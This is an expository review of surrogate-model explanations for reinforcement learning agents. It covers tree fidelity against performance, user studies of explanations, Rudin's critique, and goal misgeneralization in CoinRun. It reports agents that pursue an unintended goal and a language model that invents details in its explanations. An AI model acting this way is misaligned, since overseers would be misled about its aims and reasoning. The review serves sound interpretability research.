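Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a network that keeps a simulated power grid running. It relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected at the substations, and has 219 actions to choose from. They recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. On these they trained a tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees. Each controller then ran for 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks:

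| Controller | Agreement with network | Mean reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The forest agreed with the network much less often than the tree did, but the tree and forest performed almost equally well, and both did far better than the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked a poor action at random when several had similar probabilities, whereas the tree and forest always choose the same action in the same state. They also think the tree and forest benefited from training only on stressed states and from inputs that describe how the grid is connected.

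The tree is clearly the better controller, and Dmitruka and Freivalds present it as a candidate for that role. But it has a serious problem as an explanation of the network, because it completed at least 22 episodes that the network failed to complete. Studying the tree would not show an operator why the network lost control in those episodes, since the tree kept the grid running.

The tree also relies on different information from the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input and measured the effect on each controller. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mainly on which equipment was connected where. They acknowledge that this method can mislead when inputs are correlated. They point out that operators think about switching in terms of connections, so the tree's rules may be easier to audit. But if the measurements are right,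 the tree gives operators a familiar reason that is not the network's main one. Even a tree that always chose the same action as the network might therefore not explain the network's choices.

Zhou had already written that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable when the goal is to explain it, and Bewley calls such a result "actively bad" because it may hide the network's limitations. How bad it is depends on what the reader wants to know about the network, since a tree that leaves out the network's rare blunders may still describe its ordinary decisions well. A score slightly higher than the network's may also be due to chance.

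### How disagreements add up over an episode

Suppose a tree agrees with a network on 99% of the states in the network's episodes, and each episode lasts 200 steps. If disagreements are independent of one another, the chance that the two make the same choice all the way through is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So only about 13% of episodes match throughout. This rises to 82% with 99.9% agreement, and a tree would need about 99.97% agreement for 95% of episodes to match.

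Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. At 99% agreement, there are two disagreements per episode on average. If one episode in ten had 20 disagreements and the other nine had none, the average would be the same, but 90% of episodes would match completely. The 13% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small differences accumulate, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Some disagreements also matter more than others, which is why VIPER gives some states more weight. A tree that copies a self-driving car's network might match it at 199 of 200 steps and differ only when a child steps into the road, where the network brakes and the tree does not. The tree's fidelity would be 99.5%, the same as if its only error had been to choose a slightly different speed on an empty road.

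When a driving network brakes for a child but the tree that imitates it does not, the car hits the child if the tree is driving. If the tree only explains the network, nobody is hurt, but anyone who uses it to check whether the car brakes for children gets the wrong answer. Errors also build up differently in the two uses. An explanation of a single decision starts from the state the network is actually in, so earlier disagreements don't affect it. But if someone uses the tree to predict a whole episode, one wrong prediction can put every later one in the wrong state.

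*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which is about transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learn as they act, proves a general limit on how much disagreements between two policies can change the expected outcome. If each policy always makes the same choice in a given state, the gap is at most the full range of outcomes multiplied by the average number of disagreements per episode, counted on the first policy's states. This is because, given the same chance events, the two policies produce identical episodes until they first disagree. Under this limit, a copy can have high fidelity and still perform much worse than the network. A return lower by 30% of the possible range can result from as few as 0.3 disagreements per episode on average, which in 200-step episodes means 99.85% agreement.

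*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* uses a similar limit to relate its trees to the original networks, which control a team of simulated drones. If the trees have a collision probability p and disagree with the networks on a share ε of states, the networks' collision probability is at most p + Hε, where H is the number of steps. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the limit is about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the limit is useless in this case, as the paper acknowledges.

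The paper therefore also tests the networks directly, in 10,000 episodes. The networks had a collision probability of 0.2%, against a calculated 0.3% for the trees. The match was looser for task success, with the networks capturing all their targets in 48.2% of episodes, against 43.8% for the trees. The collision result is reassuring, but it comes from running the networks and would be equally good evidence without the trees.

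### More accurate trees, more crashes

In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) trained decision trees to imitate controllers for cars in a traffic simulator. At each step, a controller picks one of five levels of acceleration, and has to keep traffic moving without collisions. The researchers recorded 11 cars on each of five track layouts, grew a large tree with CART, and pruned it to get a series of smaller ones. They measured each tree's accuracy on held-out data and then used it as the controller for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

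Bewley later wrote that the largest trees agreed with the controller on more than 99.9% of unseen examples, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that a tree with fewer leaves changes its acceleration less often and so drives more smoothly.

Fidelity and performance diverge in this example, but the evidence is weak because there were few failures to compare. Trees that copied one controller averaged only one or two failures per 100 episodes, and those that copied the other averaged three or four, so "twice as good" may reflect only a few events. The failures included traffic jams as well as collisions. The controllers were also hand-written programs, not trained networks. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves, which another tree can in principle copy exactly. The 99.9% figure must refer to that one, since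 accuracy on the other never rose above about 97.5%.

Most disagreements can be harmless. If the driving tests also used 11 cars, a full episode contained 11,000 decisions. At 99.9% agreement, the model and the agent would disagree 11 times per episode, or 1,100 times in 100 episodes, with only one or two failures. The overall percentage does not identify which disagreements caused those failures.

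The choice of training track and input information mattered more than pruning. A tree trained only on the smallest track copied the controllers poorly on the other layouts, while one trained on the largest track did well. Trees without information about junctions were less accurate and could not drive reliably.

### A similar gap in ordinary prediction

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that a faithful copy can miss what makes a network good even when there is no agent involved. The study is about regression, the prediction of a number from a list of inputs, and has nothing to do with reinforcement learning. It measures fidelity as

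R² = 1 − (average squared difference between network and copy) ÷ (variance of the network's output)

A neural network that predicted people's medical insurance costs had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs, where 1 is a perfect match. A linear model trained on the same data had an R² of 0.78. Eshbaugh then trained a second linear model to copy the network. This copy had an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the true costs, so it predicted the true costs less well than the first linear model, which was trained without the network. The small part of the network's output that the copy missed included what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

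In another test, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices, leaving out homes in the lowest and highest tenths of the income range. The copy's price predictions were clearly worse than the network's in the middle of the range but better in the top tenth, because the network's own errors had grown there. This change could not be detected from the copy's fidelity, which was about 0.65 in both places.

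By Zhou's standard, a model meant to explain the network doesn't need to match the true costs closely. But a poor match is a problem when someone uses the model to explain why the network predicts so well. In these tests, a prediction never affects the next input, so errors can't build up. With agents, there is the added difficulty that errors build up over an episode.

### What recent papers report

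An agreement percentage is hard to judge without knowing how often a trivial copy would agree with the agent. Dmitruka and Freivalds report that one leaf of their power-grid tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses the same action. A rule that always chose this action would therefore differ from the tree on at most 10.4% of samples. If the test states were similar, the rule would agree with the network on at least 67.9% of them, compared with the tree's 78.3%. They also report that agreement rises to 99.9% when they count a match anywhere in the top three actions. But two actions dominate the network's choices, so any three that included both would often contain the right one, whatever else the tree had learned.

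The drone paper is more informative than most because it reports where the disagreements occur. About 68% are in crowded areas, and only 7% are in states where two drones are close together. The paper gives this low figure as the reason the collision results match so well, but it doesn't report what share of all states are close encounters. If that share is 7%, the trees are no more accurate there than elsewhere, and if it is 1%, they choose a different action from the agent's in about 15% of close encounters.

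The drone trees' fidelity of 97.9% also depends on 50 inputs that the researchers designed for them, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observation instead, fidelity was 78.2%. Shorter trees are easier to read but less faithful. Fidelity fell to 91.2% when the researchers limited the trees to ten questions per decision.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) sets a higher standard, although it concerns groups of language-model agents. Its surrogates predict each agent's choices without running the language model, and it tests them at four levels. The first is whether an agent's measured responses stay the same in a second, independent set of data. The second is whether the surrogate can predict conditions left out of training. The third is whether the situations a group creates for itself fall within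 the range of the training data, and the fourth is whether the surrogate can predict new runs of the whole group.

Researchers could test a copied tree in much the same way, by leaving some starting positions out of training and then measuring how well the tree predicts the network's complete episodes from those positions. A tree that agreed with the network at 99% of steps but differed at the step that decided the episode would do badly on this test, despite doing well on the usual one.

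## Do these explanations help people understand an agent?

Researchers can measure how often a surrogate agrees with a network without recruiting participants, but they need user studies to find out whether an explanation is useful to people. These studies measure four outcomes: whether participants can predict the agent's next action, whether they can identify which agent is faulty, how satisfied they are with the explanation, and how much they trust the agent.

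Researchers can check people's predictions about an agent and judgements about its faults against the agent itself, but satisfaction and trust are opinions, and a high rating isn't always a good sign. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial with 70 people that has separate hypotheses for recognising why an agent failed, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. One hypothesis is that people who receive explanations will trust the agent more, but the explanations are about things the agent did wrong, so an accurate one could be a good reason to trust it less.

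### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people recruited online, with 30 in each of four groups. The first group got explanations from the action influence model, and the second got a more detailed version whose graph included lower-level actions. The third got an older kind of explanation, which only names a relevant variable that the action is likely to increase. The fourth watched the game without explanations.

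Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing, and after each one they could ask "why" or "why not" about any action. Each answer gave a sentence and the relevant part of the causal graph. Finally, they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none, so the maximum was 16.

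| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | – |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The causal explanations also did significantly better than the relevant-variable ones (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps 0.034 and 0.006, but its comparison table and a second analysis agree on the order given here. Extra detail didn't help, and the detailed version wasn't significantly better than no explanation.

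The effect was moderate. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the mean scores were 10.90 with causal explanations and 8.47 without explanations, or about 5.5 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight.

Participants also rated the explanations on four five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the causal explanations scored:

| Rating | Advantage over no explanation | Advantage over relevant variable |
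|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (p = 0.061) | 0.87 (p = 0.012) |
| Sufficiently detailed | 0.75 (p = 0.039) | 1.01 (p = 0.002) |
| Satisfying | 0.63 (p = 0.082) | 0.74 (p = 0.029) |
| Understanding | 0.33 (p = 0.497) | 0.40 (p = 0.316) |

Causal explanations were rated significantly better than relevant-variable ones on three of the four ratings, but significantly better than no explanation on only one. The rating for understanding differed least, although people given causal explanations were clearly better at predicting the agent. None of the four trust ratings differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, the explanations did no harm by leaving trust unchanged.

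The prediction scores are the best evidence in this study, because recordings of the agent determined the right answers. But they don't show that the explanations were correct about the network. The explanations also taught people how the game works, for instance that supply depots allow a larger army, which helps people predict any sensible player. Experience with StarCraft didn't correlate with the scores, which is some evidence that game knowledge didn't raise them, but the experiment used an unusual version of the game. A stronger test would include a group that learned the same facts about the game without any reference to the agent.

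### A partial replication

The follow-up study in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* had 90 participants. It compared no explanation, the original causal explanations, and the newer distal explanations, which add a surrogate tree and a prediction of which later action the current one enables. Each person saw all three kinds, each in a different scenario, and answered four questions per scenario. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

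| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Build together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(In its comparison with distal explanations, the paper gives 50% instead of 53% for causal explanations in the fight.)

The original causal explanations did less well this time. Their advantage over no explanation was significant only in the fight, and only in a test that treats all 120 answers per condition as independent, even though each person gave four. A test that compares people's scores gives a p-value of 0.056. The causal explanations still did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, so the first result may be real but smaller than it looked.

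Distal explanations beat no explanation in every scenario, but they beat causal explanations significantly only in the building task. In that task, participants chose their own next action to support the agent instead of predicting the agent's action, so an explanation of what the agent will be able to do next is directly useful. No group received the surrogate tree without the predicted later action, so the study can't show how much the tree contributed.

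### Spotting a faulty agent

Greydanus and colleagues used their hint-pixel agents to test whether saliency maps help non-experts find a fault. They showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout. One relied on the hint pixels, which gave away an expert's move, and the other had learned from the game itself. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

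Without the maps, 11 students chose the sound agent and 15 chose the faulty one. With the maps, 18 chose the sound agent and 8 chose the faulty one. Five couldn't tell either time. The maps also changed what the students thought the faulty agent was looking at, with 21 naming the ball before they saw the maps and 21 naming the hint pixels afterward.

The second result is more convincing than the first, because it's hard to see how students could have identified the hint pixels without the maps. But everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps, so some of the improvement in choosing the sound agent may have come from watching a second time. Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test. The fault was also unusually easy to see on a map, so the study provides little evidence about subtler faults.

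Developers use explanations to look for faults in their own agents. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten people who use explanation tools at work. One had added a saliency map to a StarCraft agent and found that the agent focused on useless background. This developer suspected the reward and changed the algorithm, which solved the problem. Another had trained a decision tree to copy a network, but the tree gave trivial explanations for simple moves and obviously incorrect ones for sophisticated moves.

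Wu and colleagues then built a tool that removes an object from the agent's observations, checks how its decision changes, and describes the result in words. In a study with seven developers and seven users of their agents, the developers found 20.9% more faults and limitations than with a baseline method. With so few developers, that figure is very uncertain.

### When the explanation comes from the agent itself

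An explanation can be exact and still not help people understand an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations computed directly from the acting policy, not from a surrogate that could be wrong about it. The agent played a simple strategy game where it had to attack one of four areas each turn. It had learned a separate Q-value for each of six kinds of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort, and it chose the action with the highest total. The study could therefore show each part of the total as a bar.

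The 124 participants had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, one saw the reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored.

Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The scoring may have favoured people who saw the reward bars. Participants got credit for writing that the agent maximises its score, which the bars make almost explicit, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen the bars.

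The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. It expected large penalties for attacking friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these estimates while it was still exploring with random moves, which sometimes hit its own side. Eight of the about 60 people who saw the bars noticed the flaw, and no one else did.

The results for predictions were much less encouraging. Predictions didn't improve over the 14 turns in any group, and which explanation helped depended on the situation. On three turns, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this result to too much information. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

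Some correct predictions came from a rule of thumb. At the sixth turn, one participant who saw no explanations assumed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, and was right. At the fourth turn, another participant used the same rule and was wrong, as were 77% of all participants. A few correct predictions therefore don't show that someone knows how the agent decides, and tests need to include situations where the obvious rule fails.

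### Reading the surrogate instead of the agent

In the SILVER study, Qian and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree copied from a Ms. Pac-Man network. Participants worked out which action the tree would choose in each of four game states. The researchers recorded their accuracy and speed, then asked how much they trusted the tree. All 30 saw the tree, so the study had no comparison group and can't support the paper's claim that the method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent.

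An answer also counted as correct if it matched the tree, whatever the network would have done. Qian and colleagues kept this rule when they ran the task with 50 people for *ReShap*. In one of the questions printed there, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. The tree in the earlier paper has thresholds of 14,173.283, 2,304.729 and 6,694.608 for these features. All three values are below their thresholds, which leads to action 7, so a person can answer correctly just by comparing numbers.

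This kind of test measures whether people can follow a tree, which they must be able to do for it to be useful as an explanation. Whether they learn anything about the network also depends on the tree's fidelity. Someone who read the same project's least faithful Road Runner tree perfectly would get full marks in such a test, but would be wrong about the network almost half the time. Likewise, the trust ratings concern the tree, not the network that plays the game.

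### Why people can like a wrong explanation

Many studies only ask which explanation people prefer. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared pairs of explanations and picked the one that helped them more. They preferred explanations that covered the agent's overall strategy and gave plenty of information. These preferences are useful for designing explanations but don't show whether anyone understood the agent better.

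People who rate an explanation can judge whether it is clear, detailed and sensible, but they usually can't see what the network computed. If the agent plays well, a reason based on how the game works will seem to fit nearly everything it does. Suppose a StarCraft agent builds supply depots at fixed times. The explanation that it builds them because it needs more is wrong, but it makes sense and correctly predicts the next depot whenever the agent happens to need one. People can also come to trust the agent more, because it now seems to have a good reason for its moves.

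People can also be dissatisfied with an explanation that helps them. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues, counterfactual frames helped people identify the agents' aims, but people weren't satisfied with the frames and were significantly more satisfied with no explanation than with one of the two kinds. Prediction tests can still distinguish between similar explanations. In *RACCER* (2023), people who saw that paper's counterfactuals correctly predicted 76.19% of the agents' actions, significantly more than people who saw frames from Huber and colleagues' method.

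How people use an agent may be a better measure of their trust in it than a rating. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then saw how its behaviour had changed, either in the situation they had commented on, in one chosen to show a clear contrast, or in a random one. Average satisfaction was 4.98, 4.90 and 4.61 respectively, with no significant differences. But people who saw the clear contrast were the most willing to let the agent act for them, and their agents also performed best.

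Explanations should lead people to rely on an agent when it deserves their trust. A practitioner interviewed by Wu and colleagues described a self-driving car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road. The driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that it can't hit the pedestrian or has ignored them. An explanation that always reassures the driver would raise trust in both cases, even though the driver should brake if the car has ignored the pedestrian.

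### Testing people with a false explanation

The most direct way to test whether people respond to an explanation's accuracy is to randomly assign participants to receive an accurate explanation, an inaccurate one of the same length and style, or none. If people are equally satisfied with the accurate and inaccurate explanations, their satisfaction is not evidence of accuracy, and the same is true of trust.

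The hint-pixel agents would suit this test, because researchers know what each agent relies on. All participants would watch the faulty agent play. One group would see its real saliency map, and another would see a map made by running the sound agent's network on the same frames. If people in the second group concluded that the faulty agent had a sound strategy, the false map would have misled them.

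To reveal this, a study could ask people whether the agent would still play well if the hint pixels were blank. Asking for its next move in ordinary play wouldn't work, since the two agents play almost identically. The real map suggests it wouldn't play well without the hint, the false map suggests it would, and researchers can blank the pixels to find out. The study should also include agents that work properly, in case explanations just make people more suspicious or more trusting of every agent. Shefin and colleagues did this in a study of 270 people, scoring answers about safe and unsafe agents separately.

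None of these studies gave people a deliberately false explanation of a reinforcement learning agent, though others may have done so. The closest is *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), in which a language model turned an agent's path through a decision tree into an explanation, sometimes inventing details. The 40 people who compared explanations had no significant preference between those with invented details and those without. They also preferred the language model's explanations to a template that put the path directly into words, although the template could not invent anything.

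This suggests that people don't penalise false details in a fluent explanation, but the evidence is limited. The errors arose by accident, so the explanations that contained them may also have differed in other ways. The comparison measured only which explanation people found more helpful, not whether the false details led them to wrong predictions about the agent.

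## What follows from the fact that the explanation is not the model that acts?

People can like a false explanation, and it can even help them guess an agent's next move. The central criticism of secondary models concerns truth: people read one model and draw conclusions about another. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for it. Rudin was writing about models that inform decisions on bail, parole and medical treatment, but the argument also applies to agents:

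1. People can read the explanatory model and can't read the acting policy, so these are two different models.
2. Two different models give different outputs in some cases, or reach the same outputs in different ways.
3. The explanatory model doesn't mark the places where it differs from the acting policy.
4. A statement that is true of the explanatory model may therefore be false of the acting policy, and someone who reads only the explanatory model can't tell when this happens.

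Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong" because, if one matched the original model completely, people could use it in the original's place. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know when. Milani and colleagues make the same point about surrogates for agents when they remark that the explanation is still the approximated model.

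Rudin also concludes that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the original model either. This doesn't follow. An unreliable explanation adds no reason to trust the model, but trust can rest on other evidence, such as thousands of test episodes.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use an unreadable model if a readable one performs equally well. This rule would only matter if readable models often perform that well. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate. The inputs in that example are a table of meaningful factors, which makes it a much easier case than an agent that plays from screen images.

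### Three gaps in one grid world

The argument treats three gaps between the models as one, although they differ in seriousness. A small grid world with two rows of ten squares can show all three. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the coin lies in the top right corner against the wall, and a pit fills one square in the middle of the bottom row. A trained network moves right along the bottom row, steps up just before the pit, and continues right to the coin. It makes ten decisions, nine to move right and one to move up.

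A copy may disagree with the network in these familiar states. Suppose the copy is a tree with a single rule, "go right". It matches nine of the ten decisions, so its fidelity is 90%, but anyone who relied on it would expect the agent to fall into the pit every time. Adding a check for a pit directly ahead raises the fidelity to 100%.

A perfect score on familiar states doesn't show what the agent will do in new ones. If the agent starts in the middle of the top row with the coin at the left end, a network that seeks the coin turns left, while one that seeks the right-hand wall turns right. Both would have behaved identically in training, because the coin was always against that wall. The tree would have the same rule whichever network it copied, so reading it can't show which one it describes. A larger tree wouldn't help, and neither would DAgger, because the extra states it collects also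 have the coin at the far right.

Even a copy that always chooses the same action as the network may compute it differently. Suppose researchers retrain the network with the coin in every possible place and copy it into a tree that heads for the coin and steps around the pit. The two models agree on all 19 × 18 = 342 combinations of squares that the agent and the coin can occupy. The tree compares the coin's position with the agent's. The network might do the same, or it might store a separate answer for each combination. The difference would show only if someone edited the network or enlarged the grid. If the grid gained an eleventh column, a comparison would still work, but a list of stored answers would have no entry for the new squares.

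Rudin illustrates this problem with a dispute about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. If so, a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black could match the scores fairly well but misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

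### The agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the coin test on real networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

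A raw success rate would have hidden this, because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A tree with the rule "go right" would have predicted what Langosco and colleagues saw, unlike a tree with the rule "go to the coin". Both rules fit the training levels, so a researcher could not have used those levels to choose between the trees.

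An agent that runs past the coin could be trying either to reach the end wall or to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how good each state is and guides training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. A surrogate fitted to the critic's estimates would therefore have suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall, while one fitted to the agent's actions would have suggested that it was trying to move right.

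The amount of variety training needs to prevent this depends on the environment. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right part of a maze, it kept relying on location until the region with the cheese was quite large.

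In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. In two of their three grid worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. Training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases, but it sometimes failed too. They also prove that if distinguishing levels are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still come close to the best possible return in training. Similarly, if 1% of the test states distinguish two aims, a tree that copies the agent can get all of them wrong and still have a fidelity of 99%.

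A second model can sometimes predict behaviour in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some of them on one goal and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. In a group of 108 of these agents, giving each object a single score predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Earlier goals still influenced agents after training on later ones. A model with 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents, predicted preferences from an agent's training history alone. It could predict preferences after two-stage training even when fitted only to agents trained in one stage.

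This success depended on collecting choices that distinguish between the possible aims, which an ordinary record of training episodes doesn't contain. The patterns may also not carry over to other set-ups. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour over shape and went for the gem 89% of the time.

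### Which uses survive?

Whether a gap matters depends on what people want the copy for:

| Use of the copy | Wrong in some familiar states | Right in familiar states, untested in new ones | Same actions everywhere, different computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting familiar behaviour | Yes, within the measured error | Yes | Yes |
| Debugging | As a source of suspicions to check | Only for faults that familiar states reveal | Shows the faulty behaviour, not its cause in the network |
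| Certifying safety | Only if every disagreement is harmless | Not beyond the tested states | Yes |
| Changing the agent | Can suggest new training | Can suggest new training | Can't show what to edit |
| Identifying aims | A weak clue | No | Only as a description of behaviour |

Errors in an explanation do the least harm in debugging, because a developer can check each suspicion on the network and loses only time if it is wrong. Rudin partly concedes this when discussing an X-ray network that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or "even an explainable model", would have revealed this. But developers then have two models to troubleshoot, and a copy can't reveal a fault that it doesn't reproduce.

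A single unnoticed difference between the copy and the network can invalidate a safety guarantee. In the grid world with 342 combinations, a proof that the tree never enters the pit would also hold for the network, since their actions are identical even if the network chooses them differently. But most agents have too many possible states for anyone to check them all, so a proof about a copy, like those for VIPER's trees, doesn't carry over to the network.

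Editing a copy does not change the agent. A tree that ignores the coin might prompt a developer to retrain the network with coins in other places, but changing the network directly requires knowing how it works inside. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels, which are grids of numbers inside the network, that appeared to track the position of a piece of cheese. Altering them sent the agent to squares the researchers had chosen. On a measure of how likely the agent was to take the path to the chosen square, altering one channel scored 0.647 and altering all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese worked better than either, so the network probably had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers hadn't found. A tree trained to copy the agent's moves would not have identified any of these channels.

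An agent's aims are hard to identify partly because "aim" has two meanings. Langosco and colleagues define an agent's objective by its behaviour, as the reward it appears to pursue. Enough tests in new situations can reveal an aim in this sense. In a stronger sense, an aim is something the network represents and uses to choose its actions. The LessWrong forum question *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies* notes that behaviour consistent with maximising some quantity doesn't show that the system does so internally. Even a secondary model that reproduces the agent's actions perfectly therefore can't establish that the agent has an aim in the stronger sense.

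### Every scientific model simplifies

Critics say that copies only rationalise the original model's decisions, because they work differently from it and sometimes disagree with it. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) calls this the "rationalization objection" and replies that scientific models have both faults, yet people still learn from them. For example, the ideal gas law helps explain how pressure, volume and temperature are related, even though it wrongly assumes that gas particles don't interact. Understanding therefore doesn't require a copy to agree perfectly with the original or to calculate in a similar way.

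The criticism fails if it relies only on the two models being different. A tree that ignores tiny variations in a car's steering can still help someone understand why the car turns. In *SIDEs*, a direct reply to Rudin, Sullivan (2024) gives the example of the London Tube map, which deliberately draws the tunnels straighter than they are.

But Sullivan also asks what makes a simplification good. On one influential view, it should distort only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check this for the gas law by adding terms for the interactions between particles. These terms hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature, but they do at high pressure, where physicists use a different law. To save computing time, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption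 did affect the result, putting too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

The tree with the rule "go right" leaves out the coin. If the network ignores the coin, this omission is as harmless as the one in the gas law. If the network seeks the coin, the tree leaves out the main reason for the network's behavior. The tree alone doesn't show which is true. Sullivan applied this standard to leading methods for explaining classifiers, including feature-importance scores and counterfactuals, and found that they often fail it.

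Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, also accepts approximate explanations, provided that researchers state their limits and test the hypotheses they suggest. Oh is mainly concerned with what a model can teach scientists about the world, such as how a disease works. But Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model doesn't show that the disease works the way the model does, because two things can produce the same outcomes without sharing a structure. The same reasoning applies to a tree and a network. Their agreement can suggest how the network computes its actions, but confirming that suggestion takes other evidence, such as experiments on the network.

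### A copy as a scientific instrument

Bewley proposes treating the copy as a "scientific instrument" for examining the network and finding its flaws. On this view, the copy doesn't need to be the agent, because any instrument is separate from what it measures.

A secondary model can help explain an agent when it leads to an experiment on the agent itself. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) examines six typical questions about what drives an agent's behaviour and shows that each needs an experiment, because observation alone can't answer it. A decision tree trained to copy the CoinRun agent could have suggested that the agent was simply moving right. The passable wall would then have tested that idea and exposed the mistake if the tree was wrong.

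The comparison with an instrument is imperfect because a thermometer keeps responding to the room, whereas a finished tree has no further contact with the network. In a new state, the tree applies its fixed rules whatever the network would do, and it stays the same if developers retrain the network. Bewley wants the copy's uncertainties made explicit, but an ordinary decision tree gives an action for every state, with no warning when the state is unlike anything in its data.

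### The error can be measured

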